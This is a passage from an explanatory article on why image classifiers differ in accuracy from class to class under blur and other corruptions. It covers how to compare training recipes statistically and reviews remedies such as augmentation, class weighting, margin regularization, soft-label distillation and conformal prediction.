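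Equal accuracy on clean images doesn't ensure equal accuracy on corrupted ones. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) found that transformers tended to do better on ImageNet-C than convolutional networks with similar clean accuracy. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) found that transformers trained on a small dataset were less robust than ResNets of similar size, while those pretrained on 300 million images were more robust to most corruptions.

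Part of the disagreement comes from comparing new transformers with old convolutional networks. According to the survey *Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models* (2023), Pinto, Torr and Dokania argued in 2022 that earlier comparisons were unfair for a similar reason. When Vishniakov and colleagues used ConvNeXt instead of an older ResNet, the convolutional network and the transformer had similar average robustness across test sets that included ImageNet-C.

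Differences in training change which images a model gets wrong. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) measured the share of test images that only one model of a pair labels correctly. This share was smallest for models trained the same way from different random seeds, grew as the training methods diverged, and was largest for models trained on different datasets. But two models can miss different images in a class and still have the same accuracy on it, so more disagreement over images allows larger differences in per-class accuracy but doesn't show that they exist.

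### How to compare two recipes

Each of these studies leaves out something that a comparison of classes under blur would need. A sound comparison has four steps:

1. Match the models on accuracy under the corruption. If they match only on clean images, one may be more robust in general, and nearly every class will then appear to favour it. One can train several sizes of each architecture and choose two whose accuracy on the same blurred images is equal within sampling error. Giving one model a stronger blur would also equalise the accuracies, but the two models would then be seeing different images.
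2. Train several seeds of each recipe, from scratch if possible.
3. For each class, compare the difference between the recipes with the differences between seeds of the same recipe.
4. Confirm the classes that stand out on images that played no part in selecting them, keeping all corrupted copies of a photograph together.

For step 3, average each class's accuracy over the $m$ seeds of each recipe and take the difference. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations between seeds, the standard error of this difference is

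$$\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2}{m}}$$

Another option is to randomly reassign the runs to the two recipes many times and count how often a difference as large as the real one appears. With five seeds per recipe, there are 252 ways to divide the ten runs, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. This is above the threshold of 0.005 after correcting for ten classes, so each recipe needs at least six seeds. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the same correction requires nine seeds per recipe.

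Many large models exist in only one version, because training another would cost too much. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, propose adding the variation between seeds to the uncertainty of the comparison, using estimates from other studies:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\mathrm{SE}_{\text{images}}^2+\delta_A^2+\delta_B^2$$

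Here $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the standard deviations between seeds. In simulations of medical image analysis with both set to 1 point, a difference of about 1 point between two methods was likely to be a false positive, however many test images there were.

Sanchez and colleagues' correction may be too strict. They took the 1 point from studies with 16 to 188 test cases, where much of the variation between seeds is due to chance in which images were tested. The first term of the formula already covers some of that chance variation. They accept that the variation between seeds might be smaller on larger test sets, though they expect it to stay substantial for subgroups. It could also be large for classes under blur. If a class varied by 5 points between seeds, a difference between two single models would need to be about 14 points to stand out from that variation, even with unlimited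 test images.

### An invented comparison

Suppose a researcher compares a convolutional network P with a transformer Q on defocused images from ten classes, and both average 70% accuracy. She trains each model with five random seeds and measures its accuracy on half of the test photographs, 500 per class. Seven of the ten classes show no clear difference between the models. All the numbers here are invented.

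| Class | P, five seeds | Q, five seeds | Mean difference (Q − P) | Standard error from seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 40, 44, 52, 47, 42 | 55, 58, 51, 60, 56 | +11 points | 2.6 points |
| Dog | 66, 58, 73, 61, 67 | 60, 52, 68, 57, 58 | −6 points | 3.7 points |
| Truck | 90, 91, 89, 90, 90 | 86, 88, 87, 86, 88 | −3 points | 0.5 points |

Comparing single runs of P and Q could have been misleading. On cats, their third seeds score 52% and 51%, which would suggest almost no difference. On dogs, P's third seed scores 73% and Q's second scores 52%, a gap of 21 points. The average gap on dogs is only 6 points, and P's scores there range from 58% to 73% across seeds, so variation between seeds could easily explain the average gap.

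The differences for cats and trucks are more than four times their standard errors, and Welch's test gives both p-values below 0.005. The researcher therefore measures these two classes again on the other 500 photographs. Q is still 9 points better on cats, but the two recipes now score the same on trucks. P's advantage on trucks was consistent across seeds only because the models from every seed were tested on the same photographs, some of which happened to suit P.

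The cat result also requires checking precision, the share of "cat" predictions that are correct, because Q might predict "cat" more often whenever an animal is blurred, as in the exchange between Eskimo dogs and huskies. If precision is 78% for P and 77% for Q, Q is better at recognising blurred cats. If Q's precision is only 55%, much of its advantage comes from predicting "cat" more often, including for other animals.

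## Can the weak classes be made more robust without harming others?

A developer who can't avoid a weak class by switching models has to change how they train the model or how it reports its answers. For blur, the obvious change is to add blurred photographs to the training set. Vasiljevic and colleagues tried this in 2016 by taking a VGG-16 trained on sharp photographs and training it for three more passes through ImageNet on different mixtures of pictures. The table gives top-5 accuracy.

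| Test images | Original network | Trained on sharp and defocused images | Trained on sharp images and camera shake | Trained on heavy defocus only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 16.1% |
| Defocus, radius 4 pixels | 81.5% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 67.0% |
| Defocus, radius 8 pixels | 61.0% | 87.0% | 82.4% | 88.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 80.8% | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Horizontal motion, 8 pixels | 83.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 28.0% |

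(The blur sizes are for photographs whose shorter side is 384 pixels. The defocused training images had four different strengths of blur.)

Adding defocused images to the training data recovered 26 of the 30 points of accuracy lost under the heaviest defocus, and lowered accuracy on sharp images by only 0.3 points. The blurred photographs must therefore still have contained most of the information the network needed. Retraining also worked better than deblurring the photographs for the original network, even when the deblurring program was given the exact blur.

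The benefit depended on which blur the network had trained on. Training on defocus helped with camera shake and vice versa, but it lowered accuracy on horizontal motion by 2.7 points. The average over the five rows still rose from 77.1% to 85.7%.

The accuracies in the table also pool all 1,000 classes, so they can't show whether training on blur helped every class or helped most and harmed a few.

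### How a better average can cost a class

Training lowers the average error, which is the same whichever of two similar classes the errors fall on. Suppose that 52% of blurred husky images and 48% of blurred malamute images can't be told apart, and that a network classifies all the others correctly. The network then has to give all the indistinguishable images the same label.

| Label for the lookalikes | Husky accuracy | Malamute accuracy | Average |
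|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 100% | 52% | 76% |
| Malamute | 48% | 100% | 74% |

The choice of label changes the average by 2 points and each breed's accuracy by about 50 points. A small change in the training images could shift that choice in either direction, much as blurring human faces shifted predictions from Eskimo dogs to Siberian huskies.

Moving the boundary between the breeds could reduce errors on malamutes, but it would cause more errors on huskies. Training the network to use a feature that distinguishes more of the lookalikes could help both breeds.

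### When a cropped car looks like a wheel

Data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images, can itself create lookalikes. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) studied random resized crop, which cuts out a random part of each training image and resizes it. In the usual setting, the crop can be as small as 8% of the image. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel. The network then learns to call a wheel "car" and makes more errors on ImageNet's separate wheel class.

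Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun found in 2022 that strong crops raise average accuracy on ImageNet but lower the accuracy of some classes, by as much as 20%. To examine these losses, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with crops of different strengths and compared each class's accuracy in the usual strong setting with its best accuracy in any setting. The 50 classes with the largest losses lost about 5 points on average. Part of this is probably chance, because they selected the classes using the same 50 photographs per class that they used to measure the losses.

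Ambiguous labels explained much of the rest. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted any valid label for a photograph as correct, the average loss in those 50 classes fell to about 1 point. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11. In an extreme case, accuracy on barn spiders fell from 63% to 47% under the original labels as the crops got stronger, but under all valid labels it was highest with the strongest crops.

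To see what caused the losses, Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the main confusions in the most affected classes. They left out animals, whose labels are less reliable.

| Kind of confusion | Share | Example | Overlap in valid labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar objects | 53% | Frying pan and wok | 9% |
| Objects that appear together | 21% | Sandbar and seashore | 64% |
| Practically the same class | 16% | Sunglass and sunglasses | 87% |
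| Unrelated objects | 10% | Bath towel and pillow | Not given |

Classifying a "sunglass" image as "sunglasses" isn't really a mistake, but classifying a bath towel as a pillow is, and that kind of error appeared only with strong crops.

### Which class should change?

Balestriero and colleagues had tried the natural remedy, which was to stop cropping the classes that lost accuracy. It didn't work. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated it alongside a method of their own:

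| Crops in training | All classes | 50 affected classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| Milder for every class | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| None for the affected classes | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Adjusted for 50 classes that attract errors | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

The car example shows why the first remedy failed. Strongly cropped cars still look like wheels even if the developer stops cropping wheels, so the cars need milder crops. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore looked for the classes whose false positives had risen most under strong crops. For each class, they chose the crop strength that minimized the total of its missed images and the images wrongly given its label.

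This recovered nearly half of the difference between strong and milder crops in the affected classes. The other classes lost only 0.24 points on average, but there are 950 of them, so their total loss was about 230 points, compared with a total gain of about 120 in the affected classes. Using milder crops for every class was a much worse trade-off, with a total gain of about 260 points and a total loss of about 2,400.

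Kirichenko and colleagues defined this policy using errors on the same validation images they used to measure accuracy, so the gain may be slightly overstated. But a small vision transformer gave a similar result. Changing the crops for just ten classes raised its accuracy on the affected classes from 52.3% to 55.5%.

Other augmentations had similar effects. Mixup, which blends two training pictures and their labels, could increase confusion between related classes in CIFAR-100. Random colour changes often affected pairs of classes that differ in colour or texture. By the same logic, training on blurred images might increase confusion between classes that differ only in fine detail. But these results are for clean test images, and Kirichenko and colleagues don't list blur among the augmentations.

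### Giving weak classes more weight

Another approach is to make errors on weak classes count for more during training. Benz and colleagues gave each class $c$ a weight $\gamma_c$, which multiplies the training loss on its images. All weights start at 1. After each pass through the training images, the weights change according to the class's accuracy $\tau_c$ and the overall accuracy $\zeta$:

$$\gamma_c\leftarrow\begin{cases}\gamma_c+0.05 & \text{if }\tau_c\le\zeta\\ \gamma_c-0.05 & \text{if }\tau_c>\zeta\end{cases}$$

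If a class's accuracy stays below average for 20 passes, its weight doubles. The increase is the same whether the class is 1 point below average or 9. A class that stayed above average for 20 passes would end up with a weight of zero, but its accuracy would probably drop below average before then, and its weight would start to rise again.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, this reduced the largest shortfall of a ResNet56 from about 9 points to less than 3, while overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 91.1%. Accuracy on cats must therefore have risen from 83.7% to at least 88%. Since overall accuracy still fell by 1.8 points, the other nine classes must have lost at least 2.5 points on average.

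Benz and colleagues also tried a fixed weight for cats and left the other weights at 1. The last column follows from their figures.

| Weight for cats | Cat accuracy | Overall accuracy | Average of the other nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 92.9% | 93.9% |
| 10 | 84.1% | 90.8% | 91.5% |
| 20 | 84.6% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| 50 | 93.1% | 80.2% | 78.8% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 60.9% | 56.9% |

Weights of 10 and 20 barely helped the cat class but clearly harmed the others. With a weight of 100, the network classified 97% of cats correctly but got 43% of the other images wrong. It probably reached 97% mainly by predicting "cat" far more often. Benz and colleagues don't report precision here, but if all of the errors on other classes were "cat" predictions, only a fifth of the network's "cat" predictions would be right.

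The updating weights worked much better than the fixed ones. They improved results for cats more than the fixed weight of 20 did and reduced overall performance less. Benz and colleagues tested the weights on clean and adversarial images. Their paper also reports class results for CIFAR-10-C, but only for a network without the weights, so it doesn't show whether the weights would have helped dogs under frost.

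### Asking for a larger lead

The weights mainly moved errors from some classes to others. *Reducing Class-wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces MR², a method that aims to make the weak classes easier to separate. It builds on the finding that images of weak classes tend to have more varied representations. MR² changes the training loss in two ways.

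The first change concerns the margin, which is the lead of the true label's score over the highest other score. Ordinary training rewards a given lead equally in every class. MR² divides the leads in class $k$ by a number $\gamma_k$, so a class with $\gamma_k=2$ needs twice the lead for the same loss. (This $\gamma$ isn't the class weight of Benz and colleagues.)

To choose the numbers, Zhu and colleagues derived an upper limit on the model's expected error. The limit contains the sum

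$$\sum_k\frac{r_k^2}{\gamma_k^2}$$

where $r_k^2$ is the average squared length of the representations in class $k$. Larger values of $\gamma_k$ lower the sum but make training harder, so Zhu and colleagues fixed their average. For a fixed average, the sum is smallest when every $\gamma_k$ is proportional to $r_k^{2/3}$.

The squared length equals the squared length of the class's mean representation plus the spread around the mean. By Zhu and colleagues' figures, the spread on ImageNet is only about a third as long as the mean. Doubling a class's spread would therefore raise its $\gamma_k$ by only about 9%, so differences in $\gamma_k$ may come more from the length of the mean than from how varied the images are.

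The second change targets the spread directly by adding a penalty when the representations of two images of the same class are further apart than a set limit. The limit is the same for all classes, so the penalty mostly affects classes with varied images, which exceed it more often.

Zhu and colleagues give class figures for CIFAR-10. They used only 10% of the training images, because accuracy with all of them is so high that there is little left to improve. Here are six of the ten classes:

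| Class | Ordinary training | MR² | Gain | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 91.4% | 92.1% | 0.7 points | 8% |
| Truck | 87.1% | 89.0% | 1.9 points | 15% |
| Airplane | 76.5% | 78.9% | 2.4 points | 10% |
| Dog | 70.5% | 77.3% | 6.8 points | 23% |
| Bird | 70.1% | 78.3% | 8.2 points | 27% |
| Cat | 62.5% | 71.6% | 9.1 points | 24% |

All ten classes improved, and the three weakest improved most. This is only partly because weak classes have more room to improve, since their errors also fell by a larger proportion. A gap of 20.5 points between automobiles and cats remained.

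MR² had a similar but smaller effect on ImageNet. Zhu and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 version of CLIP further on ImageNet, with and without MR². With MR², accuracy rose from 56.4% to 59.6% on the hardest third of the classes and from 91.1% to 91.5% on the easiest third. Two older methods that give more weight to misclassified images slightly lowered accuracy on the hardest third. These methods weight individual images, whereas Benz and colleagues weighted whole classes.

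MR² also raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2% for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. However, ordinary ResNet-50s reached about 76% in several of the studies described earlier, so MR² may partly have made up for a weak training recipe.

All these results are for clean images. A larger margin on clean images should help a class under blur, unless blur also moves the representations of weak classes further. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure whether it does.

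### Sharper training labels for weak classes

The fourth remedy has been tested class by class on corrupted images, though not on blurred ones. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* presents a method called ABSLD, in which a small network (the student) learns from a larger one (the teacher). Instead of learning only which label is correct, the student imitates the probabilities that the teacher gives to all the labels, which are called soft labels.

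A number called the temperature controls how sharp the soft labels are. The teacher divides its scores by the temperature before it turns them into probabilities. Suppose it gives a picture of a cat a score of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "truck":

| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | less than 0.1% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 47.2% | 31.6% | 21.2% |

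A low temperature pushes the student harder towards the correct label. ABSLD therefore lowers the temperature for classes on which the student does badly, and raises it for the others. After each pass through the training images, the temperature $t_k$ of class $k$ changes according to the student's loss $R_k$ on that class and the average loss $\bar R$:

$$t_k\leftarrow t_k-0.1\times\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\max_j|R_j-\bar R|}$$

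The temperature for the class furthest from the average changes by 0.1, and the others change by less. All temperatures stay between 0.5 and 5. ABSLD keeps separate temperatures for clean and attacked images because it is meant for networks that resist attacks.

The corruption test used ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. RSLAD is the method that ABSLD builds on, and Fair-ARD gives weak classes more weight.

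| Method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Noise, average | Noise, worst class | Colour change, average | Colour change, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 82.9% | 66.3% | 74.2% | 49.3% | 69.9% | 53.6% |
| Fair-ARD | 83.8% | 69.4% | 75.7% | 53.8% | 69.6% | 52.1% |
| ABSLD | 83.0% | 68.1% | 74.8% | 54.7% | 69.4% | 55.4% |

Under Gaussian noise, ABSLD raised worst-class accuracy by 5.4 points over RSLAD, while average accuracy on the other nine classes stayed the same. On clean images, the worst-class gain was only 1.8 points. The larger gain under noise is encouraging because the ABSLD model was trained on adversarial attacks, not noise.

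ABSLD's advantage over Fair-ARD is much less certain. Its worst class was 0.9 points better under noise, a difference that could easily be chance with 1,000 images per class, and its average was about 1 point lower. Under the colour change, ABSLD's lead of 1.8 points over RSLAD could also be chance.

Training against attacks lowers accuracy on clean images, which is a significant drawback if attacks aren't a concern. An ordinary ResNet-18 in the same paper averaged 94.6% on clean images and scored 86.3% on its worst class, 18 points better than ABSLD's worst class. The corruption table doesn't include this ordinary network, so we can't tell whether it or ABSLD would do better on its worst class under noise.

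The paper also combined ABSLD with extra weight and stronger training attacks for the weak classes. Under a strong attack, worst-class accuracy rose from 31.0% to 35.0%, while average accuracy fell from 50.3% to 49.2%.

### A list instead of a single answer

Conformal prediction leaves the model as it is and changes the output. Instead of one label, the user gets a prediction set, a list of labels that probably contains the right one. A simple version has three steps:

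1. Give the model labelled images that it didn't train on, and record the probability it gives to each correct label.
2. Find the threshold that 90% of these probabilities reach. Suppose it is 4%.
3. For each new image, list every label with a probability of at least 4%.

If the new images come from the same source as the labelled ones, the list will contain the right label about 90% of the time. This share is called coverage. Coverage, like accuracy, can be high on average but low for some classes. One solution is to set a separate threshold for each class, but this normally requires spare labelled images of every class.

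Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, estimate thresholds for classes that have no labelled images. They use the weights in the model's last layer, because a class whose weights resemble those of other classes is probably easy to confuse with them. They fit a regression on the classes with labelled images to relate properties of these weights to the threshold, then use it to predict a correction for the remaining classes.

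For one ImageNet class, a type of audio equipment, the correction lowered the threshold from 3.4% to 1.9% and raised coverage from 65.8% to 75.0%. Across 300 classes without labelled images, it raised worst-class coverage by 5.8 points (95% interval 0.6 to 11.0) without changing the average length of the label lists. Octadion and colleagues applied only about a tenth of each predicted correction. The full corrections would have added so many labels that all thresholds would have had to be much stricter to keep the lists the same length, and worst-class coverage would have fallen sharply.

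They also found that with fewer than about 35 test images per class, no method could show an improvement in worst-class coverage, even with thresholds based on the test labels themselves. ImageNet-C has 50 images per class, so keeping 35 for testing leaves only about 15 for setting the thresholds.

The guarantee doesn't extend to blurred images if the thresholds come from sharp ones. Octadion and colleagues tested 15 types of corruption as a stress test, but they make no claim about coverage on the corrupted images. Coverage could fail on them if blur spreads the model's probability thinly over hundreds of labels. With a threshold of 4%, a list can contain at most 25 labels, and if no label reaches 4%, the list will be empty. If the model instead has a default answer such as "bottle", the list may contain only that label, so coverage would be excellent for bottles and close to zero for everything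 else.

Setting the thresholds on labelled images with the same kind and strength of blur would restore average coverage for that blur. The lists would probably become longer, since the model would be no better at recognising the objects.

### Tests under blur

None of these experiments shows that a remedy narrows accuracy gaps between classes under blur. Training on blurred images clearly raises accuracy under blur, as does the test-time adaptation method UnInfo, but the published gains are for all classes combined. The gains reported for weak classes come from tests on other kinds of images.

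MR² and ABSLD show that a weak class can improve without lowering the average of the other classes. The table compares each remedy with the training method it started from.

| Remedy | Images tested | Weak classes | Average of the other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on blurred images | Sharp and blurred | No class figures | No class figures |
| Adjusted crops for 50 classes | Clean | +2.4 points (50 classes) | −0.2 points |
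| Updating class weights | Clean and adversarial | At least +4 points (cats, clean) | −2.5 points or worse |
| MR² | Clean | +9.1 points (cats) | +3.5 points |
| ABSLD | Clean, adversarial, noise and colour change | +5.4 points (worst class, noise) | No change |
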